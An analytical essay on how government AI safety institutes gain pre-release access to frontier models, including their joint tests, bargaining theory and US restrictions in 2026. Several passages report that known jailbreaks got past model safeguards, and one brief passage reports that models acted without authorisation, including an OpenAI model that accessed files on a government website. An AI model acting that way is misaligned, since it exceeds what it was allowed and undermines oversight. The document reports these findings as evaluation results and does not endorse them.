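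*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" by US AISI and UK AISI. Both institutes tested the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, but each used its own questions. To test hacking, for example, US AISI used 40 public challenges, while UK AISI used 47, of which 32 were private.

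They also reported their results separately, and the results didn't always agree. The American team found that the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of its hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best older model, a difference of one challenge in 40. The British team found the new model ahead on tasks of moderate difficulty, with 36 per cent against 29. The institutes warned that small differences like these could be within the margin of error.

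With o1 the pattern reversed. The American team found a clear improvement, 45 per cent against 35, and the British team didn't. The institutes published two versions of the British result, so it is unclear how much it differed. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, by US AISI and UK AISI, gives o1 a score of 36 per cent on the moderate tasks, against 46 for the best older model. The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46 per cent for both.

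In the pilot, the same institutes had scored one model several points apart on identical questions. When they used different questions, it was even harder to tell whether a disagreement came from the model or from the tests. A common method would have been most useful for the unreleased models, but the two institutes' methods had less in common there than for Llama.

The American and British institutes did agree about Sonnet's safeguards, which both could get round in most cases with known jailbreaks. Their biology results can't be compared because the British institute withheld its findings on both models. American experts from the National Security Agency and other bodies helped with the o1 tests, but only on the American side. *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), from the trade publication MLex, puts "joint" in quotation marks in its headline and describes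 the testing as parallel, which is more accurate.

Neither institute said whether the companies should release the models. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that the results should not be read as a sign that the model is safe or fit for release. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the findings before launch, and the institutes published them 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

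The institutes described the access window only as "limited" and didn't publish its length. The American memorandum with Anthropic was less than eight weeks old when the upgraded Sonnet came out, so if American access depended on the memorandum, the window was shorter than eight weeks. In that time staff had to try out their tests on a small set of tasks, fix the instructions, run everything and write up the results. The o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. They had to adapt their software to it and run the full set of tests twice. They wrote that more time would have allowed clearer conclusions.

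It is hard to tell whether acting together won the institutes anything from the companies, since the terms are secret. The British institute had already tested an unreleased Sonnet in June without an American partner, so it didn't need one to get access. The American institute may have found it easier to ask for access that Anthropic had already given the British one, but that precedent would have helped even if the two had bargained separately.

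### Since 2024

No later joint report on an unreleased model appears on the public record, but both institutes continued to test the same companies' systems before release. In 2025, under its separate agreements with them, Anthropic let each institute examine several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This comes closest to a repeat of the 2024 tests, though it concerned the safeguards more than the models.

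The next joint evaluation that UK AISI and CAISI published was of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch, so the assessment did not involve pre-deployment access. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them under a custom licence.

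This time the institutes published one set of results under both names. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in the tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software exploit, while the best models succeeded about 20 times.

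The comparison depended on access that the institutes had obtained elsewhere. They tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off, which the public can't do, so the developers must have allowed it, possibly under earlier agreements. The assessment doesn't show which institute held that access or whether the other could use it directly. The British institute was also refused early access to Mythos 5.1, as Ticong reported in September, despite its partnership with the American center.

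### What joint testing gives the members

The exercises have saved the members work. Few institutes could find reviewers for ten languages on their own, and any of them can now reuse the translated prompts, which are public. The institutes' scores are also easier to compare than they were in 2024. Smaller members have made substantive contributions. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and translated material for it. A small institute can offer a developer knowledge of a language that the company's own testers don't speak, although the company could also hire translators.

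Comparable methods should also make it easier for one institute to rely on another's results, but the institutes haven't yet tried this in their joint exercises. The exercises used models that members could get for themselves, and when the British and American institutes had access to unreleased models, each ran its own tests.

There is no public record of the Network negotiating access to a model as one party, or of its members jointly refusing a developer's terms. In describing the Network's work up to December 2025, the UK government mentioned exchanging knowledge and aligning on best practices. The AI Security Institute's list of open questions from the San Diego meeting that month includes what evaluators should publish and how flexible their report templates should be, but not how members should get access to models. Developers keep their terms secret, so a joint approach could have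 gone unreported.

In the spring of 2026, several governments wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos at the same time, which would have been the time for the Network's members to use a shared channel if they had one. Britain, which coordinates the Network, and the European Commission each dealt with Anthropic separately, and there is no sign that any member asked on another's behalf.

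## When bargaining together wins better terms

Whether the Network's members lost anything by approaching Anthropic separately over Mythos depends mainly on how much a developer gains from working with a second institute when it already works with one. If the second adds little, the developer can do without it, and the institutes would get more by bargaining together. If it adds a lot, each institute is hard to refuse, and joining would weaken their position. Economists worked this out for trade unions in the 1980s.

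### One developer and several institutes

Suppose that a developer's gain, after costs such as staff time, is v(k) when k institutes test one of its AI models, with v(0) = 0. The gain may come from flaws the institutes find, from a government test the developer can cite at launch, or from government goodwill.

The institutes want terms such as a longer access window, a helpful-only version of the model or the right to publish. These terms place some burden on the developer, so the arithmetic represents them as a share of the developer's gain that goes to the institutes. This is crude, because an extra week of testing may be a very small burden on a company and very valuable to an institute.

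Economists often use a rule from the mathematician John Nash to work out how the two sides divide the gain. Each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. An institute's disagreement payoff is zero here, so it gets half the gain.

Take n institutes that bargain separately. If the talks with any one of them fail, the developer still has the other n − 1 and gains v(n − 1). That institute's agreement therefore adds v(n) − v(n − 1), and the institute wins half:

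Separate bargaining, each institute: ½ × [v(n) − v(n − 1)]

If the n institutes bargain as one party, failure leaves the developer with no government test at all. Agreement adds the whole of v(n), and the group wins half of it and shares it equally:

Joint bargaining, each institute: ½ × v(n) ÷ n

Institutes get better terms by bargaining jointly when the average gain per institute, v(n) ÷ n, is larger than the gain from adding the nth institute, v(n) − v(n − 1). With two institutes, one set of invented numbers meets this condition and another does not.

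| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from one institute, v(1) | 8 | 2 |
| Developer's gain from two, v(2) | 10 | 10 |
| Each institute wins, bargaining separately | 1 | 4 |
| Each institute wins, bargaining together | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Developer keeps, after separate deals | 8 | 2 |
| Developer keeps, after a joint deal | 5 | 5 |

Institutes are substitutes if a developer that has an agreement with one gains little from an agreement with a second. Suppose a test by either London's or Ottawa's institute is worth 8 to the developer, tests by both are worth 10, and each bargain splits the gain equally. In separate bargaining, the developer still has 8 from Ottawa's test if London refuses, so London's agreement adds only 2 and London gets 1. Ottawa also gets 1. If they bargain together, the developer loses all 10 without a deal, so each institute gets 2.5.

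Two institutes are complements if the developer gains much only when it has agreements with both. Suppose agreements with both London and Ottawa are worth 10 to the developer, and an agreement with only one is worth 2. Either institute can then take away 8 by refusing, so each wins half of that, or 4, when they bargain separately. Much of the same gain is counted in both negotiations. A joint negotiator would count it only once and win half of 10, leaving each institute with 2.5.

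The advantage of bargaining together grows with the number of institutes. If ten institutes were worth 10 to a developer and nine were worth 9.9, and each negotiation split the gains equally between the two sides, each institute would win 0.05 by bargaining separately and 0.5 by bargaining as part of the group.

All this assumes that everyone bargains equally well and that the other deals hold if one fails, so Ottawa would not reopen its agreement if London's talks broke down. Even then, the formula for separate deals stops making sense when many institutes' tests are strong complements. Suppose a developer gained 10 if three institutes all tested its model, and nothing otherwise. Each institute would claim 5, half of what the developer would lose without it. The claims would total 15, so the developer would do better to deal with none of them. A joint negotiator who asked for 5 in total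 would get a deal.

### Unions and the joint-bargaining paradox

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied two groups of workers who decide, before wage talks with a firm, whether to form one union or two. They form one if the firm can use either group in place of the other, and two if it needs both. Goeddeke (2010), in *The influence of heterogenous bargaining strengths on optimal wage negotitations*, explains why. A firm can't play substitutable workers off against each other once they are in one union. Complementary workers do better in separate unions because each union can strike without considering the other group's losses, which would make a joint union more cautious.

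*Multi-union Bargaining*, a later paper on a firm that bargains with two unions in turn, finds the same pattern of mergers. It also finds that when the two unions' workers are substitutable, the firm employs too many members of the first union at the expense of the second. Similarly, an institute that reaches a developer after another institute has settled may find little left to negotiate.

Joining forces also carries a more general risk. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, cites the bargaining theorist John Harsanyi's 1977 point that a player can end up worse off in a coalition than alone. In a simple case, a developer and two institutes divide a gain of 12 that exists only if all three agree. Each has a veto, so each gets 4. If the institutes merge and the talks become a negotiation between two equal parties, the developer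 gets 6 and the institutes get 3 each, because they now have one veto between them instead of two. Vidal-Puga describes a similar explanation, in which players who merge give up several "rights to talk" for a single one, and the outsider gains.

But the result depends on how much weight the merged party carries. Goeddeke divides a fixed cake between three parties and finds that merging two of them changes nothing if the coalition's bargaining strength is the sum of its members' strengths. In the example, a joint delegation with the strength of two would win 8 of the 12, or 4 each, as before. A delegation stronger than the sum of its members would win more. So an institute thinking of joining should ask whether the developer would give the delegation the weight of two institutes or only one.

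Vidal-Puga also works through a three-player example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. When the two partners can share information fully, merging raises each one's expected payoff from 39/32 to 40/32. When private information prevents them from achieving more as a pair than they could alone, merging lowers it from 109/96 to 108/96, a loss of under 1 per cent. The loss disappears if the merged pair may make proposals in proportion to its size, and each partner then gets 112/96. The parallel with institutes is loose, but institutes that may not share their findings with each other are closer to the pair that lost by merging.

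Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, confirm that forming a coalition doesn't help its members in what they call pure bargaining, but show that it can in other situations. One such situation, which doesn't depend on substitutes, appears in their *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, where two cable television companies in separate towns each negotiate with a local broadcaster. A merged cable company can be bolder with each broadcaster because it still has the other town's deal if talks fail. Its owners also share the risk of a breakdown, which makes both bolder.

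Institutes could win better terms by bargaining as a group with several developers at once. If the British institute dealt only with OpenAI and the Japanese one only with Anthropic, a breakdown in either negotiation would leave that institute with no access. If the two shared their results, a breakdown with one developer would still leave both with results from the other, so they could push harder in both negotiations. This works only if the institutes can share results, which the developers' confidentiality terms might prevent.

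### Are the institutes substitutes?

Developers don't publish what each institute's test is worth to them, so the evidence is indirect. A developer that wants to tell the public, or its own board, that a government has tested its model needs only one credible test. A second test strengthens that claim a little, and a tenth hardly changes it. Private evaluators can also vouch for a model, which further reduces the value of each institute's test.

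Developers' actions in 2026 also support this. Anthropic made two releases without having to wait for a missing institute. It released Fable 5 in June, three months before Bloomberg reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos. It released Mythos 5.1 without the British institute's test, although at its own government's request.

The institutes' tests differ, though, in the secret material they draw on and in what they find, as with o1's hacking skills in 2024. A company learns something from each test if it wants to know how dangerous its model is, and not only to cite a test.

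That makes the institutes weaker substitutes but not complements. If each test were worth 5 to a developer whatever the other institute did, then v(1) = 5 and v(2) = 10, and each institute would win 2.5 whether they bargained together or separately. They become complements only when having one makes the other more valuable. If a developer needed approval in every country and launched everywhere on the same day, one refusal would hold up the whole launch, and each institute would be in a very strong position. But a developer that could launch country by country would lose only one country's sales, and the gains would add up. Outside the EU, no member of the Network has been able to demand such approval, and a law requiring it would change the numbers.

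The cost of granting access affects the terms differently from the value of the test. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, summarise research on groups of buyers who face a single supplier. By the same average-and-marginal rule, a group pays a lower price than its members would separately if each extra buyer costs the supplier more to serve than the one before (convex costs), and a higher price if each extra buyer costs less (concave costs).

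The cost of giving institutes access to a helpful-only model may well be concave, because the developer has to build a secure testing system only once and can then open it to others. Suppose each institute's test is worth 5 before costs, and access costs the developer 4 for the first institute and 1 for the second. The total surplus, v, is then 1 with one institute and 5 with two. If the institutes bargain separately, each wins 2, because each can assume that the developer will build the system for the other anyway. If they bargain together, they have to bear a share of the full cost, and each wins 1.25.

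Whether joint bargaining wins better terms depends on the kind of access the institutes want. For black-box access, which takes the developer little extra work, the overlap between tests probably matters most, and joint bargaining should help. For deep access, the set-up work may be large enough to make separate bargaining better. If the developer worries most about leaks, each new institute may also be a greater burden than the last.

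A developer's preference for joint or separate deals is another clue to whether the institutes are substitutes or complements. In the table, the developer keeps 8 after separate deals with substitutes but 5 after a joint one, and with complements it keeps more by dealing jointly. A company that resists a shared channel may therefore think the institutes are interchangeable. One that proposes a single point of contact may want to save staff time, or may have noticed that two separate institutes could each hold up its launch. Horn and Wolinsky also analysed how a firm might intervene in its workers' decision to form one union or two, so a developer's advice on whether institutes should bargain together should not count as disinterested.

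### What a large institute gains from small ones

The institutes are far from equal, and the British one has the most to lose by bargaining jointly. Suppose its test alone is worth 9 to a developer, a smaller institute's test alone is worth 4, and the two together are worth 10. If they bargain separately, each wins half the value its test adds to the other's. The British institute gets half of 10 − 4, or 3, and the smaller one gets half of 10 − 9, or 0.5. If they bargain jointly, they win half of 10, or 5, which is 1.5 more than their separate total.

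If they split the 5 equally, the British institute gets 2.5, less than the 3 it could win alone. It would join only for at least 3, which still leaves up to 2 for the small institute, four times the 0.5 it could win alone. Money would be easy to divide this way, but access terms are harder, since a joint agreement would naturally give every member the same window and the same right to publish. Members would probably have to accept openly that the British institute gets more days or deeper access than the Canadian one.

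The British institute gains from bargaining jointly in this example because the developer could otherwise resist its demands by falling back on the small institute's test, which it already had and which was worth 4. If that test were worth nothing to the developer, the British institute would win 4.5 with or without a partner. Joining would then be a favour to the small institute, though possibly a worthwhile one for diplomatic reasons.

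Research on unions gives little reason to expect the stronger party to keep bargaining jointly. Goeddeke finds that when substitutable unions merge, the weaker one benefits but the stronger one may not. If the unions are complements, however, a strong union can gain by joining a weak one. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, find that when unions and the firm negotiate over jobs as well as wages, at least one group always does worse in a joint union than it would alone, even if the groups are complements. One reason is that a joint union's bargaining strength is roughly the average of its members' strengths, so the stronger group bargains from a weaker position than it would alone. A joint union also moderates its demands, because a raise for one group leaves less for the other.

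Upmann and Müller had in mind cases such as Germany's pilots, hospital doctors and train drivers, who each fought for the right to negotiate without the big industry unions. The train drivers spent almost a year in a dispute with Deutsche Bahn to get their own wage agreement. These are small groups with scarce skills, and their employers could not easily replace them. The British institute, with its hundred-odd technical staff, is the Network member most like the pilots.

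By contrast, in Horn and Wolinsky's result and in later work on unions that bargain in turn, substitutable workers merge. The results conflict partly because the models differ in what the parties negotiate about. An institute that wants a single thing from a developer, such as four weeks with the final version, is closer to the simpler models. An institute that negotiates a whole package, in which a better access window for London could mean a worse version for Ottawa, is closer to Upmann and Müller's model.

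### The private offer

Even a group that would gain from joint bargaining has trouble holding together. In the earlier example, the two institutes with substitute tests win 2.5 each by bargaining jointly. If the developer privately offers London 3, London is 0.5 better off accepting. Ottawa must then bargain alone, and because its test adds only 2 to the developer's gain, it wins 1. The developer keeps 6, compared with 5 under a joint deal, so it could offer London almost 4 and still gain.

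Ottawa can make the same calculation, and it may try to settle first. If both end up bargaining separately, each wins 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Joint bargaining wins better terms in the substitutes case, but in that case the developer can also offer one institute enough to leave and still come out ahead.

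Joint bargaining is easier to sustain because institutes deal with the same companies repeatedly. London gains at most 1.5 from defecting once, and if Ottawa then refuses ever to bargain jointly again, London loses 1.5 on every later model. One or two more releases are enough to make defecting a bad choice, and leading developers release several models a year. But this deters London only if Ottawa would find out, and because developers keep the terms secret, Ottawa might never learn of London's extra week. The partners also have to expect each other to take part in the next round. Since the American center withdrew from the joint tests, the others would have little reason to trust a promise from it to hold out with them over three releases.

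The calculation so far leaves out that the institutes also lose something by refusing a test, because their governments don't learn what the new model can do. That weakens the group's threat to refuse whenever the model matters for security, and it weakens the best-equipped member's threat most. If the British institute had held out over Mythos, its own government would have gone without that information while others shared the benefit of holding out.

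The same problem can stop an institute from holding out over a single clause. Suppose one institute would lose testing time worth 2 in a stand-off to win the right to publish without review, and that the right, once conceded, would be worth 1.5 to each of two institutes. Together they would gain 3 and lose 2, but neither would hold out alone, because it would lose 2 to gain 1.5. Each would rather the other held out, so the developer keeps its review clause.

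Sharing results makes this worse. If London passes its findings to Ottawa, the developer can refuse Ottawa access and tell it to ask London. In the substitutes example, this would raise the value to the developer of having one institute from 8 to, say, 9.5, because the second government could learn most of what it wants to know from the first test. Ottawa and London would then win only 0.25 each by bargaining separately. Bargaining jointly would still win them 2.5 each, but the developer could now offer a defector up to 4.75.

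The loss in bargaining power may not worry Ottawa much, because it wanted to know whether the model was dangerous and London has told it. An institute in that position has no strong reason to pay for its own testers, let alone join a stand-off, as long as London keeps good access and is free to share what it learns. But if London lost its access, as it did for 17 days in September 2026, Ottawa would have neither test results nor its own relationship with the developer.

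A group can encourage joint bargaining by sharing findings only with members who take part. A member that bargains separately would then lose its partners' findings as well as their trust. That would be a strange rule for a network founded to exchange knowledge, and it would punish a government by withholding safety information.

### Joint medicine buying

Governments have far more experience of buying medicines together than of negotiating over AI models. Like an AI safety institute, a health ministry often negotiates with a foreign company whose product nobody else sells, and it often signs a confidential deal.

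The best measurements concern buying within one country. Dubois and colleagues compared what public and private buyers paid for 40 medicines in seven low- and middle-income countries, including Serbia, South Africa, Tunisia and the Philippines, mostly between 2015 and 2017. Prices at first looked 40 to 44 per cent lower where the public sector bought centrally. Comparing the same product across buyers reduced the difference to about 33 per cent, and correcting for the chance that governments centralise the purchases that are cheap to centralise reduced it to 15 per cent.

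The saving shrank where there were fewer sellers. The study measures seller concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the sellers' squared market shares, which is 100 per cent for a single seller and 50 per cent for two equal ones. After the same correction, the saving disappeared at an index of about 46 per cent, so two equal sellers were too few. Without the correction, it disappeared at 87 per cent, so the threshold is uncertain. An institute that wants to test Mythos has only one seller to bargain with, because it can't learn about Mythos by testing another company's model. On these figures, it should expect no gain from joint bargaining.

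The comparison with drug purchasing is weaker than it looks. More than 95 per cent of the observations concern medicines with a generic version, which any number of firms may make, so a central buyer can threaten to go elsewhere. The study also assumes that hospitals and pharmacies buying alone take the price on offer, so central purchasing gives them bargaining power for the first time, whereas the larger national institutes already negotiate for themselves. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of bargaining power from discounts on big orders, which have no counterpart in testing.

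Buying across borders seems to follow a different pattern. Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied medicines for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and bacterial infections in 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. They agree that pooling within a country works best for large buyers in markets with many sellers, but find that international pooling lowers prices most for small buyers in concentrated markets. A small institute facing a frontier developer is much closer to the second case, though the evidence comes from medicines whose international buyers often have large donors behind them. Earlier studies disagree about how much volume helps. Dubois and colleagues cite one study in which the Global Fund's pooled buying cut the price of an HIV drug by 16 to 19 per cent, and another, using the same price database, that found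 no effect of volume for twelve HIV drugs.

The closest parallel to a few institutes approaching one developer is the Beneluxa Initiative, in which Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland cooperate on expensive medicines. Its five members have 43 million people between them, according to PMLive, a pharmaceutical trade publication. Its first joint negotiation failed. In May 2017 Belgium and the Netherlands broke off talks with Vertex over Orkambi, a treatment for one type of cystic fibrosis, because they couldn't agree on a price. About 750 Dutch patients had that type, according to the Beneluxa Initiative's *Press releases*. The failed talks left them without reimbursement for the time being, but the Netherlands reached its own agreement with Vertex that autumn. No group of AI institutes has walked away from a developer together in public, as the two countries did with Vertex.

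The next attempt, over Biogen's drug Spinraza, succeeded. Spinraza was the first approved treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that wastes the muscles and can be fatal in infancy. Van Bael & Bellis' *Beneluxa* (2018) records that Belgium and the Netherlands began price talks in February 2018 and announced their first joint reimbursement decision on 12 July. Patients in the Netherlands had access from August and those in Belgium from September. According to Citeline's *Biogen*, the two countries' coverage differed at first because their national laws differed.

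It is much harder to say whether Belgium and the Netherlands got a better price together than the Netherlands would have got alone. The negotiators focused on the medicine's value and not only on the lowest price, and PMLive observes that only the company knows how low it would have gone. The arithmetic above gives no obvious reason to expect a discount from bargaining together. A sale in Belgium doesn't replace a sale in the Netherlands, so Biogen's gains from the two sales roughly add up, and in that case the buyers get the same terms together as apart. The two countries certainly saved work by sharing one assessment of the evidence.

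The joint talks also left others out. Ireland was negotiating entry to Beneluxa at the time, but confidentiality rules kept it from even knowing about the Spinraza talks, according to an answer to a deputy in the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament. Joint talks by the British and American institutes could leave Canada's equally uninformed. By January 2024 Ireland was a member, and it joined Belgium and the Netherlands in a successful negotiation over Libmeldy, a treatment for a disease that affects at most one person in 40,000, as reported in Beneluxa Initiative's *Belgium and the Netherlands complete joint HTA report on gene therapy Hemgenix* (2024).

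Beneluxa also shows how long joint bargaining can take. Under the procedure presented in Adams (2022), the countries' assessors have 60 days to review a company's file before expert committees and outside consultants comment on it. Negotiation then requires the agreement of all parties and must finish within 120 days once it has begun in Belgium. The 120-day limit alone is four times the longest window in the American executive order. A medicine will still be the same in a year, but Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about three months. Institutes could bargain jointly at that speed only if they settled standing terms in advance instead of starting again for each model.

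Two other differences matter more. Health ministries pay for the drugs they bargain over, while institutes pay nothing for access to models. A drug company that fails to reach a deal also loses its sales to that country's patients, whereas a developer can still sell its model to everybody in the country. The Dutch could cost Orkambi's maker revenue by holding out, but if an institute refuses a deal, the developer loses some expert advice and a mention of the institute's testing in its launch announcement.

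The Netherlands could not have obtained the drug Spinraza by letting Belgium buy it, because a dose given to a Belgian patient cannot also treat a Dutch one. But ten governments can use the same test result if the developer's terms allow it. An institute therefore has more reason than a health ministry to stay out of the negotiation and wait for its partner's report.

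## How a developer's home government can block access

In 2026 the United States government, a member of the Network and the home government of most leading developers, showed that it can take away a developer's freedom to accept whatever terms it likes. It did so by a formal order in June and by a private request in September. The bargaining arithmetic was based on the assumption that developers have this freedom.

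### The June directive

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, in a letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the export control covered even foreign employees of American companies and people defending allied countries' networks. American export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the order was so broad. A day later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

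The British institute had already done its work on the two models. A minister said on 16 June, in a House of Lords exchange on AI and national security, that it had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release. Another speaker complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. As written, the directive also barred the institute's staff from access, except any American citizens, so they could not have gone back to check a result.

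According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost this access days later because of the directive. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The directive was in force for 18 days, so it can't explain most of that wait.

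American users lost the models too. Among them, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote to the administration asking it to reverse the ban. The group included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models had the same weakness that Amazon's researchers had reported in Anthropic's.

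The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. There were more than 100, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Nobody has shown that the protest caused the reversal, but an order that deprived American companies of a product they were using was bound to meet resistance at home, unlike one that affected only foreigners.

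The government could also limit access less formally, by asking the developer. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because the government had asked it to.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. That is doubtful, because companies that promised in 2023 to show the institute their models had already released some without doing so.

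Anthropic and the institute both confirmed the exclusion. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter to a House of Commons committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

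De Zoete presented this as a restriction on everyone abroad, and the passages the press quoted contain no complaint about Anthropic or Washington. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came in the same week as that of Mythos 5.1. He wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This falls short of access to every such model, and Mythos 5.1 was a version of the model whose hacking skills had worried governments since April.

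If no organisation outside the United States had the model, none of the Network's other members had it. The Network's EU member is the Commission, not ENISA, which started work on Mythos 5 nine days after Anthropic released that model's successor. Press reports on Mythos don't mention whether Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Australia or Kenya ever had early access.

It is less clear who decided to exclude the institute. The Next Web, summarising the Financial Times, says British officials feared a protectionist turn among American AI companies, which suggests they held the companies at least partly responsible. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out, but it said in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners. The U.S. government evidently had some say over who could use the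 model. After losing two products for weeks in June, Anthropic had good reason to ask Washington first, even without a new order.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a wider British fear that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. It also reported that groups on the left and the right had asked the White House to publish its framework for testing models.

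### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Two days earlier, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met Trump at the United Nations on the same day.

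The evidence for the request comes from anonymous sources. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not respond, and both companies declined to comment. The request very probably existed, because sources in two governments with different interests agree that it did. But its text is not public, and outsiders can't tell whether it covered every new model, when it was due to end or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

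According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Politico described the companies as having to choose between disappointing the British institute and displeasing Trump's White House. The events of June had shown the possible consequences of displeasing the White House, and a request from the US government didn't need to be binding to be effective.

The senior official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model". If that is right, the policy predated the report and may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with such a policy, since the British institute tested it before release. Washington may have finished its own tests of Astra early or applied the policy unevenly.

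A rule that America tests first can leave the British institute no time to test a model before launch, even if it doesn't ban British testing. If a company allowed the full 30 days of June's executive order and American testers needed 25, the institute would get five days. If they needed all 30, it would get none. The institute could still use the model after launch as any customer can, but with the safeguards switched on, and it couldn't do even that if the model were sold only to American organisations.

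The official's reason was that the United States wants to secure its own systems before partners receive a new model. This makes sense for models that are good at finding security flaws, because a government that tests first can fix the flaws a model finds before more people can use it to find them. The British institute's tests that summer, in which models acted without authorisation, had also shown that testing can go wrong. In the week of the Politico report, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

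But the rule also let the smaller tester go first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that the British institute had more overall capacity than the American center, and called the decision a "worrying precedent". If he is right about capacity, delaying the British tests delays some of the findings that would help Americans repair their systems, unless other American agencies make up the difference.

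Other explanations don't involve software repairs. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, argued in September that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Neither spoke for the administration. The reason matters because a government worried about unrepaired systems should let the British institute in once the repairs are done, whereas one that objects to foreign oversight would still have no reason to.

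The British government avoided a public quarrel. It repeated that the institute was working closely with the US government and the companies, and that "no country can tackle" the risks of AI "alone". Business Standard reports that officials played down the likely effect of the request. This approach was sensible if they hoped to settle the matter privately, but it meant that Parliament and the public learned about the problem from journalists.

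### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Reuters repeated the report in an article published by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Narayan, the British AI minister, said the next day in a speech at Imperial College London that the government had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" for the institute to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. According to NDTV Profit, the Telegraph wrote that Narayan himself had lobbied for the change, and he credited the King's summit with helping to secure it.

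The word "retain" covers only access that the government had not already lost. Reuters noted in its story for The Indian Express that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini, the best-known example in the speech, is Google's model, but the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example doesn't show that the institute still had access to their models. He didn't say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or Anthropic's next model. When journalists pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

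The Politico and Telegraph reports appeared seventeen days apart, but the restriction may have lasted for a different length of time. It may have begun by 1 September if the request was an existing policy, as the American official said, and it may have ended some days before anyone reported it. The reports of the reversal mention no written agreement, so a future request could restore the restriction as quietly as this one was withdrawn.

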